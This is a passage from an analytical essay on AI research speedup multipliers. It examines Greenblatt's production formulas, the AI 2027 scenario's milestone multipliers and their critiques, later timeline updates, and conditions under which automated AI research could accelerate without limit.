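| Labor exponent | Software progress from 4x labor | Overall progress from 4x labor | Labor uplift needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5x | 1.3x | 21x |
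| 0.5 | 2.0x | 1.7x | 6.3x |
| 0.55 | 2.1x | 1.8x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.6x | 2.1x | 3.7x |

If a company's researchers really were four times as fast, its overall progress could still be well under twice as fast, or already more than twice as fast. Better surveys of researchers would not resolve this, because the uncertainty is about how much their extra speed contributes to overall progress.

Anthropic's own conversion was much more conservative than any row of the table. The company estimated that doubling overall progress by making staff more productive would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed, which suggests about 40x. Greenblatt was very sceptical. Under his formula, a 40x labor uplift makes overall progress more than five times as fast. The labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value he finds plausible, for a doubling to require 40x. He suggested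 that the survey might mostly reflect general impressions that don't clearly correspond to any definition of uplift. He also cited a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which, as he understands it, puts the requirement at about 8x.

At one extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models software progress as depending only on experiment compute, partly for simplicity. This is equivalent to a labor exponent of zero, so no labor uplift could speed up software progress in the model.

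The form of the equation matters as well as the exponents. A Cobb-Douglas function has no ceiling: with enough labor, a company could reach any pace of progress on the chips it already has. Extra thought can indeed save compute, since careful researchers choose better experiments and learn more from small ones. But at some point they have to test an idea at something like full size. If labor cannot make up for missing compute beyond a certain point, a better formula is

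software progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ is another way of expressing how well the inputs substitute for each other. At ρ = 0 this becomes a Cobb-Douglas function with equal exponents, and the further ρ falls below 0, the worse they substitute. Davidson tabulates the resulting ceilings in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. The other columns below follow from the same formula:

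| ρ | Software progress from 4x labor | Ceiling with unlimited labor | Labor uplift needed for 2x overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0x | none | 6.3x |
| −0.2 | 1.9x | 32x | 7.7x |
| −0.5 | 1.8x | 4x | 14x |
| −1 | 1.6x | 2x | impossible |

The choice of ρ changes the answer modestly for a labor uplift of 4 and greatly for large uplifts. At ρ = −1 the formula is Amdahl's law again, with labor as half of the work, so software progress can never go more than twice as fast. Overall progress then can't exceed 1.67 times its old pace, so labor alone could never reach a threshold of 2. A ρ of about −0.67 would make Anthropic's 40x figure roughly correct.

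Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. These estimates come from the wider economy, and a factory's need for machines may be a poor guide to a laboratory's need for chips. The ceilings also depend on giving labor and compute equal weight at their present amounts. If a company is short of researchers today, so that compute should have a weight of only a quarter, the ceiling at ρ = −1 is 4 instead of 2.

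Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how easily compute and researchers substitute for each other, using data from AI companies. They collected 27 observations of staff numbers, wages, chip prices and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers in those years. If companies responded by using far more compute per employee, the two are good substitutes. They estimated σ at 2.58 with this approach, well above the 1 that a Cobb-Douglas function implies.

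But models grew larger over the same decade, so an experiment close to the size of the best models needed more compute each year. When Whitfill and Wu counted how many such experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to about zero, meaning no substitution. Neither estimate is very reliable, because Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute and assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the lower estimate, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Greenblatt's formula falls between the two estimates and is a reasonable working assumption for uplifts below about 30, the range he intends it for.

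### The baseline and the counterfactual

A research speedup multiplier is the current rate of progress divided by a past rate, called the baseline rate. The choice of past period can change the multiplier. For example, if a company now gains 24 points a year on some measure of ability, it is progressing twice as fast as in a year when it gained 12, but only 1.6 times as fast as in its best earlier year, when it gained 15.

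AI may also have been helping during the baseline period. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compares recent progress with an earlier period. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives that period as March 2024 to October 2025, when programmers were already using AI. If AI made progress 1.2 times as fast on average during that period, and AI then doubled that pace, progress would be 2.4 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's threshold uses a different baseline, the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much.

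Comparing two periods can show that progress sped up, but not how much of the change AI caused. That requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the research behind the scenario *AI 2027*, use one to define the multiplier as the number of weeks of work without AI that would produce as much software progress as one week with it, when neither side may greatly increase its compute. They exclude only AI systems released after 2024, while Greenblatt excludes all AI, or everything later than 2020, so his definition would give the same laboratory a somewhat higher multiplier.

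The hardest part of the counterfactual is deciding what the company would have done with its other inputs, such as compute, without AI. Suppose AI makes researchers four times as fast, and the company responds by giving them four times as many chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, software progress is then four times as fast, with labor contributing a factor of 2.1 and compute a factor of 1.9. Someone who holds compute fixed will credit AI with a 2.1-fold speedup, while someone who thinks the company bought the chips because its researchers had become so productive could credit AI with the full fourfold speedup.

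Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, separates the contribution of research compute from that of AI. METR had attributed about 80 percent of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, but he calculates that the share falls below half if the company increased its research compute in step with AI uplift. His argument that it did so rests largely on the company's incentive to avoid wasting money on fast researchers who lack chips. The distinction matters for policy because, if chips account for much of the acceleration, limiting research compute would slow it down even if AI models kept improving.

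Kwa gives an example in which the two ways of counting differ widely. If experiment compute grew eightfold in two years while labor uplift reached 3.5, research inputs would be 5.1 times their former level, but AI labor would account for only a factor of 2. Progress would not necessarily be 5.1 times as fast, because laboratories were already adding compute before AI helped much and needed some of that growth to maintain their old pace.

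### Why a constant speedup needs more and more help

Laboratories needed growing inputs because ideas get harder to find. Researchers make the easy improvements first, and each further gain takes more work. Whitfill and Wu write the pace of software improvement as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the efficiency of the software, F is the research effort that labor and compute produce together, θ is a constant, and λ allows for the losses when people work in parallel. If φ is below 1, a fixed amount of effort yields smaller and smaller percentage gains as A rises.

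Suppose, as a made-up example, that software efficiency doubles every year and each doubling takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last. Before AI, the company maintains this pace by adding enough people and chips to multiply its research effort by 1.5 each year. AI then provides a labor uplift of 3.5, which doubles research effort in Greenblatt's formula, and software efficiency begins to double twice a year. After one year at this pace, the next doubling is 2.25 times as hard as it was when AI arrived. Added people and chips supply a factor of 1.5, so AI must supply another factor of 1.5. To keep software progress at twice the old pace, labor uplift must rise from 3.5 to about 7 after one year and to about 15 after two.

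Cotra applies this reasoning to Anthropic. She estimates that the company would initially need a multiplier of 4 to 9 to double its overall progress. After several months at the faster pace, she thinks it would need about 10x to maintain that pace, although she considers that number very uncertain.

If labor uplift stayed at 3.5 in the made-up case, software progress would slow to 1.5 times the old pace after one year and about 1.3 times after two. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's multiplier would stay at 2, because people working without AI would face the same harder problems. A week of work with AI would still achieve as much as two weeks without it.

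## The speedup factors in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month forecast in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research and builds a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. It gives figures for the multiplier throughout its rise from barely above 1 to 2,000. The *Takeoff Forecast*, by Kokotajlo and Lifland, gives the calculation behind the final year. The multipliers measure only software progress, with a nearly fixed supply of compute.

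The scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the team began writing. At publication, the team thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI that can do almost everything, but their median dates were somewhat later. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that a vague story is more likely to come true than a detailed one, and that the team wanted theirs to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed.

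### Four milestones

Kokotajlo and Lifland define four milestones and attach a multiplier to each:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Software progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding in AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and cheaper | 5x |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All of AI research, as well as the best human researcher but faster and cheaper | 25x |
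| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250x |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000x |

AI 2027 defines a superhuman coder as an AI that finishes coding tasks thirty times faster than the company's best coder, and that the company could run in thirty times the number of its human researchers using 5 percent of its compute. People would still decide which experiments to run. A superhuman AI researcher would also make those decisions, at the same speed and in the same numbers.

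AI 2027 also defines "vastly better" using ratios. If the company's best researcher is worth three median researchers, a superintelligent AI researcher has to be worth about nine of the best. Artificial superintelligence has to meet the same standard in every profession.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critical post about the forecast, reports that the AI 2027 team put the speedup multiplier between 1.03 and 1.3 in early 2025. The team expected it to reach only 1.05 to 1.6 when AI matched the best human coders on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Almost all of the predicted rise therefore depended on systems that did not yet exist.

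### Turning decades of human work into months

The calculation assumes that a superhuman coder exists in March 2027. For each gap between milestones, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long the company would take to cross it without AI's help, with the same researchers and chips. They then estimate how much AI would speed up the work.

AI 2027 gives a 15 percent chance that no work is needed to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman AI researcher. Otherwise, its median estimate is four years of work. It could take about two years if the AI lacks only skills that better training exercises could teach, or about five if those exercises need much more compute or if somebody has to make a scientific advance first. Including the 15 percent chance of zero, the median is about 3.4 years.

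At 5 times the human pace, 3.4 years of work takes eight months. At 25 times, it takes seven weeks. The forecast falls between the two because the multiplier rises along the way. Kokotajlo and Lifland interpolate exponentially, which means that each equal share of the work raises the multiplier by the same factor. It is 5 at the start, about 11 halfway through and 25 at the end. If humans alone would need H years and the multiplier rises from a to b, the calendar time is

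H × (1/a − 1/b) / ln(b/a)

For this gap, that is 3.4 × (1/5 − 1/25) / ln 5, or about 0.34 years. Four months after March 2027 is July 2027, the date in the forecast. The same formula reproduces their medians for the other gaps:

| Gap | Human-only time | Multiplier | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman researcher | 3.4 years | 5x to 25x | 4 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent researcher | 19 years | 25x to 250x | 3.6 months |
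| Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250x to 2,000x | 2 months |

More than a century of human work takes about ten months. Adding the medians of separate steps gives only an approximate total, and the team's own simulation gives a little over a year.

The human-only times are very uncertain. To get 19 years for the second gap, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the field will have had about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches a median OpenBrain researcher. Five more years produce a superhuman researcher, which brings the total to 15 years, a factor of 1.5. The second gap is twice as large as that step, so the total has to grow by 1.5 squared, to about 34 years. If the step from median to superhuman researcher took ten years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years for the second gap. For the last gap, their 80 percent range runs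 from 2.4 years to a million years.

The simulation draws human-only times from these wide ranges but treats the multipliers as exact, which Kokotajlo and Lifland list as a limitation. Their published range for superintelligence, from June 2027 to after 2100, is therefore too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty they acknowledge.

### What the milestones add to the scale

*AI 2027* combines named events, like those in the older single-trigger stories, with a continuous scale of research speedup. When OpenBrain gets a superhuman AI researcher, the multiplier only rises from just under 25 to just over 25.

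The takeoff in AI 2027 is short because the speedup multiplier keeps rising. If it stayed at 5 after the first milestone, the remaining 117 years of human work would take more than 23 years, and superintelligence would arrive around 2050. Someone could therefore accept the milestones, their order and the amount of work between them, but reject the rising multiplier and expect no intelligence explosion.

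The milestones affect the result because they determine how much work happens at each speed. If the forecast had no superhuman AI researcher and the multiplier rose smoothly from 5 to 250 over the first 22.4 years of human work, that work would take about thirteen months instead of eight. In the forecast itself, the multiplier reaches 25 after only 3.4 years of work, so the company does most of the work at a multiplier above 25.

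The fastest period begins when the first milestone, a superhuman coder, arrives. The team estimated that date separately from the takeoff calculation, mainly from AI's scores on coding tests. The multiplier then determines how long the period lasts. The forecast links the milestone to the multiplier through a single assumption, that a superhuman coder means a multiplier of 5. But a company could reach a multiplier of 5 without a superhuman coder, or have a superhuman coder and a multiplier of 2.

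### Where the factors came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland reached 5x by asking what a research team would do if coding took almost no time. They guessed that coding itself would be about 100 times faster, and that waiting for experiments and thinking about results would then limit progress. The gains would come from using compute better:

| Effect of a superhuman coder | Guessed factor |
|---|---|
| Giving all the chips to the most important project for a time | 1.5 to 3 |
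| Running smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Catching bugs and stopping failed runs early | 1.2 to 2 |
| Testing more things in each experiment | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that identical copies share | 0.8 to 1 |

Multiplied together, these give 5.8x, which they reduced to 5x and called "just a guess".

The same method gave 417x for a superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too high and used two other methods, which gave 26x and 24x. The first of these starts with researchers who work thirty times as fast on the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenth of the compute would cut their speed to 60 percent of normal. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 percent, because frontier research needs more compute, and extrapolated to 22 percent for a thirtieth of the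 compute. (Their formula gives 26 percent, a small difference.) Thirty times 22 percent is a speedup of about 7. They multiplied this by 3 for thirty times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then reduced the result because the workers would be copies of one another.

The other method used interviews in which five current or former employees of AI companies estimated how much thirty fast copies of every colleague would speed up overall progress. Their answers ranged from 1.5x to 20x and averaged about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled the average to convert it to software progress, then multiplied by 2.5 to account for quality.

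The close agreement between 26x and 24x gives only limited reassurance because both estimates use the 2.5, which comes from eight friends of the team who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They were asked how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was 6.25x. For choosing and interpreting experiments alone, a skill researchers call "research taste", the median was 3.25x. Squaring 3.25 gives roughly 10, the factor used to raise the multiplier from 25 to 250. The last increase, to 2,000, is another rough adjustment.

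The interviews also give a reason to doubt the 5x. When the five employees estimated the separate benefits of faster labor, their factors multiplied to about 14x, nearly three times their direct answers. People seem to overestimate a speedup when they guess its parts and multiply them. Correcting for a similar bias in the superhuman coder estimate would lower it from 5.8x to between 2x and 3x. Starting at 2x instead of 5x would lengthen the first gap from four months to about seven. The takeoff would still be fast, but progress before the first milestone would also be slower.

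Four professional forecasters from FutureSearch, an outside company, estimated longer gaps. They put the first at 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and three of them put the second at one year instead of 0.3.

### The bet against Amdahl's law

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* praises the forecast as the best-researched case for short timelines but argues that it is weak evidence for any particular date. The forecast depends on many guesses in a row, so confidence in the end result should be much lower than confidence in any one step.

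The main objection is to the size of the multipliers. AI research includes cleaning data, designing tests, managing training runs and checking safety, as well as coding and choosing experiments. Some of this work will be harder to automate. By Amdahl's law, a speedup of 25 is possible only if less than 4 percent of the old work continues at its old pace. For a speedup of 2,000, the limit is 0.05 percent, or about fourteen seconds of an eight-hour day. The post uses the phrase "pricing to perfection" for the assumption that so little work stays slow.

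Kokotajlo and Lifland had anticipated the objection. Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same tasks, but a better researcher does different ones. If a company learns three times as much from each experiment, it progresses three times as fast even though no experiment runs any faster. An AI that is slow at running experiments could therefore more than double the pace of progress by choosing experiments well, even if running them used to take half of researchers' time.

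The critic answers that research isn't simply the product of two factors, and that good judgment about experiments will probably come late. Both points seem right, but the reply to the critic still defeats the strict version of the argument, in which the share of time a task takes puts a fixed ceiling on the speedup. The remaining disagreement is about how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments. Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement. They argue that human ability shows no sign of leveling off at the top and that people are unlikely to be near the limits of intelligence. These reasons make a large improvement plausible but don't support any particular number.

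One commenter on the post pointed out that its arguments would apply equally to pure mathematics, which needs hardly any compute. Yet a billion copies of each of the thousand best mathematicians, all thinking a thousand times faster, would surely speed up mathematics more than a thousandfold. On this view, a persuasive case against large multipliers must rest on scarce chips, not on the variety of research tasks.

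The critic had assumed that the superhuman AI researcher milestone meant an AI good at a fairly narrow set of research tasks, so that everything outside the set would hold it back. A commenter thought such an AI would probably have to compete with the best human experts at nearly everything except vision. One of the forecast's authors said the definition covers whatever researchers and engineers at AI companies now do to improve AI's research abilities. The critic agreed that his use of Amdahl's law had depended mostly on this misreading, and said he might have more to say about the human-only times.

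The multiplier of 25 is easier to believe if a superhuman AI researcher can do everything, but such a system is harder to build, so the time needed to build it would be a better place to object. Even so, doubling the time humans alone would need to close the first gap adds only four months to the forecast, because AI is already speeding up the work. That time would have to be ten times as long, or 34 years, to add three years.

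The critic also suggested watching whether AI speeds up a steadily wider range of research tasks. AI could already speed up a few kinds of task enormously in 2025, so further gains on those would be weak evidence that the forecast was on course. Even a modest speedup across a widening range would be better evidence.

### The December 2025 model

The team replaced the whole method at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) uses equations, rather than multipliers assigned to milestones, to produce a continuous path for AI's abilities and their effect on research. The milestones are points along that path.

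The first milestone is now the automated coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff but doesn't have to be as fast or as cheap as the superhuman coder. The superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers obsolete, is still a milestone.

As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. Coding labor and experiment compute together determine how many experiments the company can run, and neither can fully replace the other. Research effort is the number of experiments multiplied by research taste. AI's taste also improves with effective compute, and AI takes over from the least skilled researchers first. Software efficiency S then grows at the rate

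growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

where β says how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth in S raises effective compute, and the loop starts again.

The last step corrects an important mistake in the team's earlier timelines model, which left out diminishing returns. The model implicitly assumed that a permanent research speedup of 2 would double the growth rate of software efficiency forever.

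With Lifland's median settings, the new model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2031. The old model had predicted January 2027, or September 2028 under a more cautious assumption about progress on coding tasks. The largest part of the five-year difference from the earlier date, about two years, came from assuming that AI speeds up research less before the milestone. The multipliers for this period are between 1 and 5, and they get much less attention than the 250 and the 2,000. The new model lowered them partly because of the diminishing returns and partly because the old ones rose too quickly between the present and the superhuman coder, which was partly due to a bug. Slower growth in compute and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute as a separate input added another, and revised estimates of other quantities added the rest.

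The new model also predicted a slower takeoff. It gave a 38 percent chance of going from superhuman coder to superintelligence as quickly as the old model's median. Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted the results using their own judgment. Lifland's median date for the automated coder was mid-2032, and Kokotajlo's was 2030.

To link measured abilities to full coding automation, the model used METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. A commenter who was collecting data on how time horizon relates to research speed thought nobody knew the answer. He also thought a company could automate most of its coding with a horizon far shorter than 125 years, one value the team had discussed. Kokotajlo had similar doubts and wrote that he would rather extrapolate the coding speedup itself, if somebody measured it every six months.

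### Comparing the scenario with 2026

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, while scores on a well-known coding test were behind.

The research speedup was much further behind. The blog Second Thoughts used the team's own estimates to put it at 17 percent of the predicted level, and objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction. The team replied by pointing out that AI companies' revenue had since exceeded the scenario's predictions. Revenue is good evidence that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up research.

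Part of the shortfall came from the starting estimate. *AI 2027* appeared before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. The AI Futures Project later decided that it had overestimated the speedup in early 2025, and that the speedup in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for the start of the year. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 1.9 by the end of 2026.

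By August the team had begun to do what Kokotajlo wanted, predicting the arrival of the automated coder from the coding speedup. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) extrapolates the speedup minus 1, since a speedup of 1 means no help. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making coding twice as fast, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of about 20. The excess has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, giving a date of May 2028. *AI 2027* had worked in the other direction, using a milestone to determine the multiplier.

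Other methods, based on revenue and on time horizons, gave similar dates. Kokotajlo's overall median date for the automated coder was November 2027, Brendan Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. The AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

Three months later, one new estimate changed their minds. METR reported that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this into a 1.7-fold speedup of overall progress due to AI, which it places five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speedup that large by November 2026. If software accounts for two thirds of overall progress,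 as Greenblatt estimates, a 1.7-fold overall speedup requires software progress to be about twice as fast. That is slightly more than the scenario's 1.9 for the end of the year, so the claim that progress was ahead of the scenario is reasonable, although the five-month figure depends on further modeling.

All of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given it a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. The simpler methods in the November update support dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them extends recent progress with no further acceleration and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The full model gives February 2027 if it must match the 1.7-fold speedup, and a later date if it must also match an estimated 1.2-fold speedup in May.

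The change depends heavily on one uncertain measurement. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true rate of progress was anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If it was 1.3 times, and AI accounted for the same 80 percent of the increase, the speedup from AI would be only about 1.24.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses different data to argue that the scenario is far ahead of reality. He compares the task lengths the scenario predicted with those OpenAI and Google report for AI's work inside their own companies. At an 80 percent success rate, the scenario's tasks are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. In February, METR's benchmark had shown time horizons growing at almost exactly the pace of a central version of the forecast, so the gap may mostly reflect the difference between tidy test problems and ordinary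 research work.

Naam's figures and METR's could both be right. AI that completes thousands of short tasks can greatly speed up a company's research while people manage the long projects. A superhuman AI researcher has to manage those projects itself, so a forecast that extrapolates from the multiplier to that milestone assumes AI's ability to do long, messy work will catch up within about a year.

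## Whether gradual acceleration has a critical point

Yudkowsky compares AI self-improvement to a nuclear pile. The reaction dies out if k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next generation, is below 1, and runs away if k is above 1. The operators raise k gradually by withdrawing the control rods, and nothing in the pile changes abruptly as k passes 1.

A pile below that point can still multiply neutrons greatly. One neutron from outside leads to a total of 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons. The total is 2 when k is 0.5 and 100 when k is 0.99, but in both cases the reaction stops unless more neutrons come from outside.

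AI research may have a critical point of this kind, at which feedback from AI to AI research becomes strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without the continual additions of staff and chips it needed before. The progress multiplier could rise as smoothly as Christiano expected and still pass such a point. Anyone who wants to set an alarm at that point needs to know the multiplier's value there.

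### The condition under full automation

The condition is easiest to derive for software progress when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

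If the second doubling takes three papers instead of six, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come even faster. Research gets harder in both cases, but in the three-paper case the difficulty grows more slowly than the workforce.

The general rule needs one parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. One software doubling then requires cumulative effort to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. Twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is therefore

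2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

When r is 1.2, this factor is 0.89 and progress accelerates. When r is 0.8, it is 1.19 and progress slows down. If the first doubling takes one month, later ones take this many months:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.19 | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5th | 2.0 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10th | 4.8 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 20th | 27 | 1 | 0.11 |

The critical point is r = 1. The second doubling takes about as long with r slightly below 1 as with r = 1.2, but the twentieth takes more than two years in the first case and about three days in the second. Taken literally, r = 1.2 also implies infinitely many doublings in about nine months. That can't happen, because r would fall toward zero as software approached the physical limits of the chips. Nobody knows how much progress is possible before then.

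Full automation would speed up research whatever the value of r, because it would add a huge workforce at once. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in 2025, and guess that full automation would cut this to a month or two. If it fell to one month, the software progress multiplier would be 6. If r were 0.7, the first five doublings would then take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would become about 30 times more efficient in ten months, and progress would then slow further. If r were 3, the first five doublings would take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The initial multiplier is 6 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which side of the critical point a company is on.

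### Estimates of r

Nobody has to wait for full automation to estimate r. The same quantity describes how much software improves when human researchers do more work, so past progress can be compared with the growth of the research workforce. Eth and Davidson collect central estimates from several fields, most of them by Epoch AI:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
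| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure, which is the roughest, comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. The estimates for computer vision, the area most relevant to modern AI, range from 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson then raise their estimate, perhaps by a factor of two, for improvements made after a model's main training, and perhaps by two again for new abilities that efficiency figures don't measure. After these adjustments, their best guess is 1 to 4.

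They cut the range to 0.5 to 2 because the historical gains came while researchers were getting more chips every year, and full automation with fixed hardware would remove that growth. The critical point is in the middle of this range. Their evidence makes self-sustaining acceleration plausible, but their corrections are as large as the effect they are trying to detect.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), Anson Ho of Epoch and Parker Whitfill of METR describe how widely experts disagree. Their own central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. The 90 percent intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so only the third excludes values below 1.

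Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use these estimates to calculate how fast progress would accelerate. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They use an equation like Whitfill and Wu's, with labor as the only research input:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where A is software quality and E is the amount of research labor. β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find, λ measures how much extra labor speeds up the work, and r is λ/β. The averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, each later one takes 76 percent as long as the last, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

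A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe given the usual losses from working in parallel. Suppose instead that λ were 1, so that doubling the number of researchers only doubled the rate of progress. If r stayed the same, the tenfold speedup would take about 23 months. But if β stayed at 1.01, r would drop just below 1 and there would be no sustained acceleration.

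What counts as a doubling of software also matters. Chan and colleagues distinguish the compute needed to run an AI system from the compute needed to train one to a given level of ability. If the compute needed to run a system halves, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, which is what the derivation assumes. Halving the training compute instead lets the company train a more capable system, and somebody has to decide how many extra researchers the added ability is worth. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still doubles, but call this assumption potentially questionable. Existing estimates of r for AI research use training efficiency, which is the harder of the two to convert into a workforce.

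The resulting error could go either way. One brilliant researcher may achieve something that no number of mediocre ones could, in which case the formula understates the value of gains in ability. On the other hand, some improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The historical data count these gains as software progress, but they would have been smaller without growing compute. Ho and Whitfill measure research labor by counting published authors, which is imperfect. Economists have tested these equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, far slower than doubling every month.

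### Feedback before full automation

People still do much of the work of AI research, so r alone cannot show whether feedback is self-sustaining today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that covers partial automation. They ask whether progress would keep accelerating if nobody added any more people or chips. It would if

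(return to research) × (research effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from software) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. The terms multiply because an improvement has to pass through all three steps, so one weak step can keep the product below 1. The first term is r again, except that it counts both chips and people as research inputs. If AI does all the research and doubling software efficiency doubles research effort, the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

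Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one scale. They estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, so the first term is 1. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. The loop sustains itself only if those points double research effort, which means each point must raise it by roughly 15 percent.

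They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It also covers only labor, and applying Greenblatt's exponent for labor reduces it to about a twofold rise in research effort, or 5 percent per point.

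By this calculation the loop is too weak to sustain itself, though the margin is uncertain. One cited estimate is that software efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research inputs still tripled, the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below 9 but still above 5. The threshold may also be higher. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so research inputs may be growing faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower the return to research.

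The 9 percent is also an average over more than a year, and recent models may have added more. If the uplift went from 1 to 2 over the first twelve points and from 2 to 4 over the last four, the average would still be 9 percent per point, but the recent gain would be 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. The condition depends on how much the next improvement in AI adds to research, and the total speedup so far doesn't determine that. A company with a multiplier of 1.5 could be past the critical point if each new model helps much more than the last, while one with a multiplier of 4 could be short of it if the gains are leveling off.

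A loop can also cross the threshold and fall back, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training has two equally expensive parts and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that part almost free, the total cost falls by only about half. Similarly, code that already gets half of a chip's theoretical performance can become at most twice as fast. AI is likely to help most with work whose results are easy to check, so the first spurt could come from such work and end when the easy gains run out.

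### Self-amplification without visible acceleration

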